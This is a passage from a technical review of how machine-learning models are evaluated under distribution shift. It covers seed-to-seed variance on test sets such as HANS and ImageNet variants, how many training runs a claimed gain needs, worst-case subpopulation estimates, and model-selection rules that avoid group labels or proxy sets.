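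Their language experiment pretrained a larger BERT five times and fine-tuned each version 20 times on MNLI. Accuracy on MNLI stayed between 83.4% and 84.4%, and its rank correlation with accuracy on HANS was only 0.07. They also ran stress tests, which alter MNLI pairs, for example by adding spelling errors. Accuracies on two versions of the spelling test, built from different genres of text, had a correlation of about 0.8, but the correlation was only 0.3 for two versions of a test that makes the sentences differ in length. Accuracy on HANS had correlations between −0.1 and 0.2 with accuracy on the stress tests. The correlation was only 0.2 even for a stress test aimed at word overlap, the weakness that HANS tests for. That stress test adds a meaningless phrase such as "and true is true", and it had a higher correlation (0.4 to 0.5) with a negation test that also adds a meaningless phrase.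 Accuracy thus seems to correlate more strongly between tests that look alike than between tests that target the same weakness.

Jordan (2023) found a similar result for images in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, after training 1,000 copies of a small network on ImageNet. Differences between copies in ImageNet-R accuracy explained 14% of the variation in their ImageNet-Sketch accuracy. For every other pair among ImageNet, ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet, the figure was below 1%. Jordan attributes the exception to the many sketch-like pictures in both ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. Copies that happened to be good at sketches had no noticeable advantage on ObjectNet, which shows objects in unusual poses and against unusual backgrounds.

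These copies differed far less than the BERT models did, and the limited size of each test set adds noise, so the true correlations are probably higher than the measured ones. But Jordan had enough copies to detect even a weak relationship, and ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet showed none.

### Why some scores vary so much

Let $c_i$ be 1 if a trained model gets example $i$ right and 0 if it doesn't. Over repeated training runs, the variance of accuracy on $n$ examples is

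$$\mathrm{Var}(\mathrm{Acc}) = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_i \mathrm{Var}(c_i) + \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i\neq j}\mathrm{Cov}(c_i,c_j).$$

The first sum is noise from individual examples, and its contribution shrinks as the test set grows. The second comes from examples that a model tends to get right or wrong together, and a larger test set of the same kind doesn't reduce it.

Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020), in *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, found that covariance between examples accounts for most of the variance in accuracy between runs on unstable test sets such as HANS. A model that misreads one pair from a HANS template will probably misread many of the others. In McCoy and colleagues' results, mean accuracy on the 5,000 word-overlap pairs without entailment was 28%. If mistakes on these pairs were independent, the standard deviation between runs would be at most 0.6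 points. It was 12 points, about what a test of 14 independent examples would give.

Jordan used the same split to separate real differences between models from test-set noise. The real standard deviation between copies was 0.034 points on the ImageNet distribution, 0.071 on ImageNet-V2, about 0.18 on ImageNet-R and ObjectNet, and 0.257 on ImageNet-Sketch. Copies of this network that perform almost identically on familiar images therefore differ more on shifted ones, though still only slightly.

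Zhou and colleagues compared checkpoints within runs, as Boglioni's team later did, but without controlling for in-distribution accuracy. Scores on the standard SNLI and MNLI test sets had correlations above 0.95 with one another but low correlations with scores on the specialized test sets. On a stress test of numerical reasoning, accuracy could change sharply between neighboring checkpoints, so a published score may depend on exactly when training stopped.

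### How many runs a claimed gain needs

Suppose a researcher trains two methods $n$ times each, and accuracy has a standard deviation of $\sigma$ between runs of either method. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of $\delta$ at the usual 5% significance level, the researcher needs about

$$n \approx 15.7\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

runs of each method. The table applies this formula to the spreads that McCoy and colleagues found on HANS pairs without entailment, rounding up. Subject-object swaps are one of the five kinds of pair in the lexical-overlap row.

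| HANS pairs without entailment | Range over 100 runs | $\sigma$ | Runs for a 5-point gain | 10 points | 20 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-object swap | 0–66% | 17 | 182 | 46 | 12 |
| Lexical overlap | 5–55% | 12 | 91 | 23 | 6 |
| Constituent | 3–24% | 4 | 11 | 3 | 1 |
| Subsequence | 1–14% | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

With only one run of each method, the difference has to exceed about $2.77\sigma$ to stand out from chance. For lexical overlap, that is 33 points. The reweighting method of Clark and colleagues raised accuracy on those pairs by 28 points, which would not be convincing from a single run of each model.

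Detecting a gain in the overall HANS score takes fewer runs because accuracy on the entailed half barely changes from one run to the next. Lexical-overlap pairs without entailment make up a sixth of the test, so their variation alone gives the overall score a standard deviation of about two points. A researcher would need about five runs of each method to detect an overall gain of 3.7 points, the size of Q-Diversity's, but could need many times more to detect a gain on the weak group.

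Ten runs can show that a score is unstable, but they are too few to show whether runs that score high by chance on one test set also score high on another. With ten runs, a measured correlation of zero is compatible with true values from about −0.63 to 0.63. With 100 runs, that range narrows to about −0.2 to 0.2.

### Repeated training in 2026

Runs of newer models can also score almost the same on one test set and very differently on another. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) fine-tuned Granite-Speech-2B, which connects an audio encoder to a language model, to transcribe speech. They did this six times from the same released weights, changing only the seed. The runs' word error rates were within 0.04 points of each other on LibriSpeech, the source of the training recordings. On Common Voice, another collection of recordings, the gap between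 the best and worst runs was 8.57 points, and the run with the lowest error rate on LibriSpeech had the highest. Across three runs of a version four times as large, the gaps were 0.06 points on LibriSpeech and 2.66 points on Common Voice.

Ginjala and colleagues also tested the model on Fair-Speech, which labels speakers by demographic group. Error on recordings of Black speakers, the worst-served ethnic group, varied by 4.68 points across the six runs. The usual error bar, calculated by resampling the test recordings for a single run, was only 1.76 points wide. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports a similar discrepancy for a fine-tuned language model, whose results varied between runs about twice as much as the usual error bar indicates.

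The speech experiments also offer evidence on whether an overall score can stand in for differences between groups. For each run, the researchers divided the worst-served group's error rate by the best-served group's. The correlation between this ratio and overall error was 0.94 for accents, 0.51 for ethnicity and essentially zero for gender. These figures are rough because they come from few runs, but they suggest that overall error was a good proxy for the accent gap but not for the gender gap.

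Training on about twice as much speech, with more varied recordings, reduced the effect of the seed on these gaps but didn't remove it. Ginjala and colleagues estimate that detecting a difference of 0.5 in the ratio would take five runs per system for ethnicity but 94 for accents. They warn that estimates from six runs are accurate only to an order of magnitude.

Repeating only the fine-tuning can miss much of the variation. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, pretrained 278 small language models on artificial statements about the positions of 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. The statements identified each city only by a code, so the models had to infer the map. Yang and Park then fine-tuned the models on questions about angles. Each question used cities from either the Americas or the rest of the world,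 never both.

The median model reached 89% accuracy on new questions of the same kind. Accuracy on questions that mixed the two regions ranged from 7% to 50%, although the models' final pretraining losses were all within 5% of each other. For most models, changing the fine-tuning seed mattered much less than changing the pretraining seed.

Yang and Park traced the difference to the models' internal maps. They trained two poor models to imitate the internal activations of a good one, and accuracy on mixed questions rose to 27% and 28%. Training them to imitate the good model's outputs instead left accuracy near 7%. Imitating activations also raised accuracy on a shifted test from 25.6% to 40.3% in Pythia-160M, a small model trained on real text.

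D'Amour and colleagues also found that BERT's pretraining seed affected its stress-test scores. Developers rarely pretrain a large language model several times, so all its fine-tuned versions share the effects of a single pretraining seed. Ten fine-tuning runs from the same starting weights can show that one fine-tuning method beats another on that model, but the advantage might not hold with a different pretraining seed.

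### Real shifts and artificial substitutes

Wenzel and colleagues compared 31,000 networks that differ in much more than their seed. The networks span nine architectures, all pretrained on ImageNet, and vary in how much data they were fine-tuned on, how that data was altered, and whether fine-tuning changed the whole network or only its last layer. The data come from 36 datasets in ten tasks.

For each pair of original and shifted datasets, the researchers asked which measurements best predict accuracy on the shifted one. Some measurements are popular because they need no new images. Corruption tests damage the original test images with blur, noise and similar effects, in this case 17 kinds at five strengths. Adversarial tests make tiny pixel changes chosen to fool the network.

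Wenzel and colleagues found that ordinary accuracy predicted accuracy on shifted data better than any other measurement that uses only the original dataset. Scores on corrupted and adversarial images also correlated with shifted accuracy, but mainly because accurate networks do better on all of these tests. When they fitted a straight line predicting shifted accuracy from ordinary accuracy and correlated the residuals with each measurement, corruption and adversarial scores added little. Accuracy on other real shifted datasets for the same task was a better predictor than ordinary accuracy, and it still correlated with the residuals.

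A factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying quantities behind many measurements, supported the same conclusion. One factor appeared almost only in measurements on real shifted data and was nearly absent from the corruption and adversarial scores. The team concludes that artificial corruptions should not replace real held-out data. As a partial exception, corruption scores were more useful for networks trained on artificial images, such as sketches, and tested on real photographs than for networks trained on photographs and tested on artificial images.

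This seems to contradict Boglioni's team, who found no dependable relationship between shifted test sets. But Wenzel and colleagues' networks include strong and weak architectures, trained on anything from ten examples per class to a full dataset, so they differ in large and lasting ways that a second test set can detect. Their other shifted datasets also share a task, and often a kind of shift, with the one they try to predict. In several tasks, all the datasets show the same categories in different visual styles, whereas HANS and SciTail have much less in common. Where a task had several other datasets, Wenzel and colleagues averaged the scores, which reduces noise.

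The straight-line adjustment may also create part of the agreement. If shifted accuracy rises along a curve as ordinary accuracy increases, and two datasets have similar curves, fitting straight lines leaves similar residuals on both, even when ordinary accuracy fully explains shifted accuracy. Boglioni and colleagues avoided this by fitting flexible curves, though they report that using straight lines instead made little difference to their results.

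### Which claims each design can test

The studies differ mainly in what they vary between models, and this determines which claims they can test.

| What varies | Studies | Claim it can test |
|---|---|---|
| Time within a training run | Zhou and colleagues; Boglioni and colleagues | A checkpoint chosen on one shifted set will do well on another |
| Random seed | McCoy and colleagues; D'Amour and colleagues; Jordan | A run chosen on one shifted set will do well on another |
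| Architecture and training settings | Wenzel and colleagues | A network chosen on some shifted sets will do well on another set for the same task |
| Training method, with several runs of each | (none of these) | A method that improves one shifted set will improve others |

Papers on robust training usually depend on the last claim. Low correlations across seeds do not refute it, because a new method may change something that the seed does not. It could then raise both scores by ten points even if the two vary independently from run to run. The low correlations do show how easily a single run can produce a gain on one test set that is absent from the others.

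Testing the last claim would require many methods, enough runs of each to measure its gain, and an adjustment for ordinary accuracy. Even then, scores averaged over whole test sets would provide little evidence about the worst group.

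## Estimates that use no shifted test set

A group that is rare in the training data usually also appears in small numbers in ordinary test data, so researchers can look for a model's weak groups there without collecting or building a shifted test set. Some methods estimate how badly the model could do on any sufficiently large part of the data. Others replace the missing group labels with something researchers already have, such as class labels or the model's own mistakes.

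### The worst part of the data

In *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, Li, Namkoong and Xia consider every subpopulation that makes up at least a share $\alpha$ of the data. Nobody has to list these subpopulations, but someone has to choose the attributes $Z$ that can define them, such as a patient's age and the scanner used. If $\ell$ is the model's loss on a case, then $\mu(Z) = \mathbb{E}[\ell \mid Z]$ is its average loss on cases with attributes $Z$, and the worst-case performance is

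$$W_\alpha \;=\; \max_{Q\,:\,\text{share of } Q \,\ge\, \alpha} \; \mathbb{E}_{Z\sim Q}\big[\mu(Z)\big].$$

There can be infinitely many subpopulations $Q$, but the one with the highest average loss consists of the share $\alpha$ of cases with the highest $\mu(Z)$. Adding more cases couldn't raise the average, because their losses are no higher than those already included. $W_\alpha$ is therefore the average loss over the worst $\alpha$ of cases, known in finance as conditional value-at-risk.

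Suppose a model's error rates on ten scans, given the age and scanner, are 60%, 40%, 20%, 15%, 10%, 10%, 10%, 5%, 5% and 5%.

| Smallest share allowed ($\alpha$) | Scans in the worst subpopulation | Worst-case error ($W_\alpha$) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 60% |
| 20% | 2 | 50% |
| 30% | 3 | 40% |
| 50% | 5 | 29% |
| 100% | 10 | 18% |

The same calculation gives a certificate of robustness. A hospital sets the highest average error it will accept and finds the smallest $\alpha$ at which $W_\alpha$ stays within that limit. With a limit of 40%, the certificate here is 30%, so every subpopulation defined by age and scanner that makes up at least 30% of the scans has an average error of 40% or less. A smaller certificate is better because it covers smaller subpopulations.

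The size of a known group can help in choosing $\alpha$. For data on the blood thinner warfarin, Li, Namkoong and Xia suggest 5%, the share of the least represented race among patients aged 50 or older. The guarantee then covers every group of that size that $Z$ can define, including combinations of traits that nobody thought to check.

### Predicting the loss before averaging it

In practice, nobody observes $\mu(Z)$. The data show only whether the model was right or wrong on each scan. If any model got two of the ten scans wrong, sorting by actual mistakes would give the worst fifth an error of 100%.

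Li, Namkoong and Xia therefore set aside part of the test data and use the rest to train a second model that predicts the first model's loss from $Z$. To estimate $W_\alpha$, they take the fraction $\alpha$ of the set-aside cases with the highest predicted loss, average those predictions, and correct the average by comparing predicted and actual losses on the same cases. If the second model predicts 50% error for the worst fifth but the first model gets 58% of those cases wrong, the corrected estimate is about 58%. They repeat this until each part of the data has been set aside once, then average the results.

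With the correction, the estimate can converge at the usual statistical rate even if the second model learns more slowly. But if the second model is bad at identifying difficult cases, it will select cases that are not the worst, and the estimate will tend to be too low. A reassuring result may therefore be due only to a poor second model.

The researchers compared four models that predict the best warfarin dose, using data on 4,788 patients and letting $Z$ include every recorded feature. Linear regression did about as well as more complex models, even on the worst 5% of cases. But all four models did much worse on those cases than on average, with losses up to six times as high.

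### A test on satellite images

Li, Namkoong and Xia tested more directly whether the estimate can identify a model that will do well on later data. They used FMoW, where a model assigns satellite images to 62 categories of building or land use, and computed $W_\alpha$ on 11,483 validation images from the same years as the training data. $Z$ included location, region, cloud cover and other recorded details.

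The table compares a CLIP-based model with three networks pretrained on ImageNet, using the validation images and later images. One of the three networks used invariant risk minimization (IRM), which aims to learn features that let the same final classifier work best on every training source. The loss is cross-entropy, which heavily penalizes confident mistakes.

| Model | Accuracy, 2002–2013 | Loss, 2002–2013 | Accuracy, 2016–2018 | Accuracy, Africa 2016–2018 | Loss, Africa 2016–2018 |
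|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-based | 61% | 2.78 | 56% | 38% | 3.08 |
| DenseNet, ERM | 61% | 2.78 | 53% | 33% | 5.41 |
| DenseNet, IRM | 59% | 2.44 | 51% | 31% | 4.46 |
| DPN-68, ERM | 61% | 2.75 | 53% | 31% | 5.61 |

The models had nearly the same average accuracy on the validation images, and the IRM model had the lowest average loss. But the CLIP-based model had a much lower $W_\alpha$ than the other three, and the gap grew as $\alpha$ shrank. The CLIP-based model also did best on the later images, both overall and in Africa, the region where all four models were least accurate.

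This is encouraging, but it is close to a single observation, because the test mainly compares one model with three others that score within two points of each other on the later images. Earlier work had also given the researchers reason to expect CLIP-based models to be robust.

Some of the difference in $W_\alpha$ may come from confidence rather than accuracy. A model that gave all 62 categories equal probability would have a loss of $\ln 62$, or about 4.13. DenseNet trained with ERM had a higher loss in Africa despite getting 33% of the images right, so many of its mistakes must have been very confident. A user who needs only the predicted category would care more about the five-point accuracy gap between DenseNet and the CLIP-based model.

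### What the chosen attributes leave out

The estimate doesn't require group labels, but it does require $Z$, and it can fail to detect a model's reliance on a cue unrelated to $Z$. Suppose that for every combination of age and scanner, 5% of scans have misleading metal tokens, and a model gets 80% of those scans wrong and 5% of the others. Its average error is then 8.75% for every combination, so $W_\alpha$ is 8.75% for every $\alpha$, even though the worst group has an error of 80%.

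Adding attributes to $Z$ makes $Z$ more likely to capture the cue, but it also makes the estimate more pessimistic. Every new attribute adds subpopulations without removing any, so the true $W_\alpha$ rises or stays the same. On the satellite images, adding the correct label to $Z$ made the estimates much worse for all four models. If $Z$ contains the whole image and its label, the worst subpopulation consists of the model's mistakes, and the estimate gives the same limits as counting mistakes on a proxy set.

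Even with a wide $Z$, the estimate can't account for cases missing from the test data. If no patient in the data has a new kind of implant, no subpopulation will show how the model handles it. The estimate also doesn't cover changes to the inputs within a group, such as blur from a new scanner. The later satellite images may contain such changes, so the calculation could not have guaranteed the CLIP-based model's success on them.

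### Worst-class accuracy

Researchers choosing a model without group labels can still compare its accuracy across classes. Yang and colleagues tested this as a rule for when to stop training. They computed each checkpoint's accuracy on every class in the validation data and kept the checkpoint whose lowest class accuracy was highest. The table shows how many points of worst-group accuracy this rule lost compared with the best checkpoint, which researchers can identify only with group labels.

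| Dataset | Classes listed as imbalanced | Loss when choosing by worst-class accuracy | Loss when choosing by overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | yes | 0.4 | 30.9 |
| MIMICNotes (clinical notes) | yes | 0.1 | 19.9 |
| CelebA | yes | 5.0 | 18.6 |
| CivilComments | yes | 3.2 | 13.7 |
| MIMIC-CXR (chest X-rays) | no | 0.9 | 5.1 |
| MetaShift | no | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Average | | 1.8 | 15.0 |

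Most of the benefit comes from the four datasets where some classes are much rarer than others. Overall accuracy can hide failure on a rare class, and the weakest group often belongs to that class. In CelebA, for example, blond men are a small part of the blond class, which is the smaller of the two classes. On MetaShift, where Yang and colleagues list no class imbalance, the rule is only 0.4 points better than overall accuracy.

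Worst-class accuracy is much better for choosing between checkpoints than for estimating worst-group accuracy, because a model can do well on both classes and still do much worse on one group, as in the Waterbirds example. Yang and colleagues found that models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower worst-case precision, so choosing models by worst-group accuracy could mean more false alarms in a hospital.

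*Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) used worst-class accuracy to tune a new training method. The researchers split the validation data in half, retrained the network's last layer on one half and chose settings on the other. The method's worst-group accuracy was 92.2% on Waterbirds and 84.4% on CelebA, compared with 92.9% and 88.3% for DFR, which uses group labels. Worst-class accuracy, which requires only class labels, can therefore be good enough to tune a competitive method, at least on these benchmarks.

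### Groups inferred from a trained model

A trained model's behavior can also help to find groups within a class. *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation* (Ghaznavi, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues, 2024) introduced EVaLS, which uses this behavior for both training and model selection. EVaLS starts with an ordinary ERM model and divides the validation data into two parts. It takes equal numbers of the highest-loss and lowest-loss examples in each class from one part and retrains the model's last layer on them. High-loss examples often come from rare groups, so this sample is more balanced than the original data.

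Ghaznavi's team uses the other part to decide how many examples to take. An existing algorithm, EIIL, splits these data into two environments in which the relationship between the ERM model's predictions and the correct labels differs as much as possible. The team then divides each environment by class and picks the setting with the highest accuracy on the worst of these sets. On datasets with spurious correlations, the share of a class that belonged to its minority group differed by an average of 28.7 percentage points between the two environments. The environments therefore don't match the groups closely, but a model that relies on the spurious correlation should do worse in one of them.

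| Dataset | ERM | EVaLS, no group labels | Same training, selected with group labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 66.4% | 88.4% | 89.4% |
| CelebA | 47.4% | 85.3% | 84.6% |
| UrbanCars | 18.7% | 82.1% | 83.5% |

Selecting models by inferred environments instead of real groups changed worst-group accuracy by at most 1.4 points. On Waterbirds, it also increased the standard deviation over three runs from 0.3 to 3.1 points.

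EVaLS doesn't work on every dataset. In the rarer class of CivilComments, the minority share differed by only 0.8 points between environments, and in two of the MultiNLI classes it differed by 1.1 and 1.9 points. Ghaznavi and colleagues explain that the attributes in these datasets don't predict the label strongly enough to show up in the model's final layers, and they therefore limit the method to spurious correlations. They could detect the problem because both datasets have group labels. A hospital that hasn't identified the cue its model relies on would have no group labels to check against, and could mistake a meaningless split for a useful one.

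They also tested a case with a second, unlabelled shortcut. Each picture showed an object from CIFAR-10, which determined the label, above a red or green digit or piece of clothing. They treated the type of lower image as the known shortcut and its color as the unknown one. When color matched the label in 95% of cases, DFR with labels for only the known shortcut did about 35 points worse than DFR with labels for both. EVaLS, which used neither set of labels, did better than a version selected with labels for the known shortcut. A proxy built around one known cue can therefore work less well for selection than a rough split based on the model's own behavior.

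### Subgroups built from visual concepts

In *ConceptScope*, Choi and Lim (2025) use a labelled image collection alone to look for shortcuts that people can recognize, which inferred environments don't identify. They train a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites another model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large set, and apply it to CLIP. Many of the features correspond to visual concepts such as a beach or a turtle's shell.

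For each class, one method hides the part of an image that shows a concept and measures how much CLIP's confidence in the class falls. It also measures CLIP's confidence when only that part is visible. The concepts that matter most in these tests are target concepts, and the rest are context concepts. A context concept that is unusually strong in images of the class is a bias concept. In ImageNet, for example, about 75% of leatherback sea turtle images show a beach and only 15% show the turtle underwater.

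On benchmarks with known shortcuts, Choi and Lim retrieved the ten test images that most strongly showed each suspected bias. On Waterbirds and CelebA, all of the retrieved images had the correct spurious attribute. On versions of NICO++, 73% to 74% did, compared with 60% to 67% for the best earlier method.

They then split the ImageNet test images into four subgroups by whether the target and bias concepts were stronger or weaker than average for the class. Across 34 models, accuracy tended to be highest when both concepts were strong, followed by images with only a strong target concept, only a strong bias concept, and neither. Models that did better on images with both concepts strong also tended to do better on images with neither.

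That last subgroup is a poor substitute for a worst group. The object is only weakly visible in its images, so a model could fail on them without using any shortcut. It is more informative to compare images that all have strong targets but differ in whether the bias concept is strong or weak, because the object is clear in all of them. Even then, a weak bias concept means only that a familiar cue is missing, whereas waterbirds on land have a background associated with the wrong class.

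The method also depends on what CLIP represents. Choi and Lim say that medical images would need a sparse autoencoder trained on such images, perhaps with a different underlying model. A hospital could ask radiologists which of the resulting concepts should not affect a diagnosis, and label images for those concepts. It could then compute worst-group accuracy for them or include them in $Z$.

### How model selection brings the groups back

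These estimates matter for comparing methods as well as for a hospital, because someone must choose each method's settings. JTT did much better on Waterbirds when researchers used group labels to choose its settings, but they wouldn't have such labels if the shortcut were unknown.

Shifted data can supply the same kind of information. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020), which introduced DomainBed, compared three ways to choose settings: using validation data from the training sources, holding out each training source in turn, and using validation data from the test source. The table gives average accuracy on Colored MNIST, with each source serving in turn as the test source.

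| Data used to choose settings | ERM | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| Training sources | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| Each training source held out in turn | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| Test source | 58.5% | 70.2% |

IRM is 11.7 points ahead of ERM when researchers choose settings using data from the test source, but slightly behind when they use validation data from the training sources. This is probably because settings that use color score better on ordinary validation data, while settings that ignore color score better on data with the opposite color pattern. IRM may be able to learn a better classifier, but researchers have to know which settings produce it.

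Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a method for unseen sources is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings. They do not consider selection on the test source valid for benchmarking. When they used it to explore what a method could achieve, they allowed only 20 settings per method and did not use the test source to decide when to stop training.

Using a proxy set for selection causes a similar problem. If identical training runs have a standard deviation of $\sigma$ on the proxy, the best of 20 runs will score about $1.87\sigma$ above the average. BERT's overall score on HANS has a standard deviation of about two points between runs, so choosing the best of 20 would add about 3.7 points without improving the training method. Some of that gain would remain on new HANS pairs, because some runs rely less on word overlap. But it would be evidence about word overlap, the shortcut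 already used to choose the run, and very weak evidence about any other shortcut.

### Keeping the proxy out of the choice

In a fair test of robustness to an unknown shortcut, researchers make every choice, including when to stop training, without group labels or the proxy set. They can instead use worst-class accuracy, inferred environments or $W_\alpha$ on ordinary validation data. They should fix the selection rule in advance and give the baseline the same number of attempts. After choosing the models, they can score them on the proxy or, for a benchmark with known groups, use the test set's group labels to compute worst-group accuracy. *Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information* follows the central part of this approach by using no group labels in training or tuning.

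A hospital should use scans from a second hospital if they help it choose a safer model. It then needs scans from a third hospital to test that choice, because it has already used the second hospital's scans to choose the model.

*A^2* (Rammohan, Ha and Vondrick, 2026) uses a small network to find the main object in a picture and a larger one to classify crops around it. Its main comparison uses the same two crop sizes on all five benchmarks. With those sizes, the method raised the score for the weakest group or class on three benchmarks, including from 92.8% to 95.3% on Waterbirds, but lowered it from 75.9% to 70.8% on a new set of animal pictures. Sharing the crop sizes limits tuning to each benchmark, though the choice would still reflect the benchmarks if their scores had influenced it.

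Rammohan's team also tried choosing which network layer to use to locate the object. They chose it using ImageNet images with boxes drawn around the objects, and kept that choice for the five benchmarks. When the chosen layer was not the last one, results improved in 40 of 60 cases and worsened in 19. The choice required neither group labels nor scores from the benchmarks, because ImageNet supplied the boxes.

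*Let Samples Sing in Chorus* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) looks for possible shortcuts by comparing how several representations divide the examples within a class. A fixed rule determines whether to include one of these representations, a rescaled version of the model's own features. Part of the rule compares the number of apparent errors that the representation helps to correct with the number of examples it flags although the model already handles them well. With ten such examples in total, a split of eight to two passes this part, but seven to three does not. The rule uses no group labels or test scores, but the method also has numerical settings, including the strength of a penalty, and for a fair comparison these would have to be chosen without either as well.
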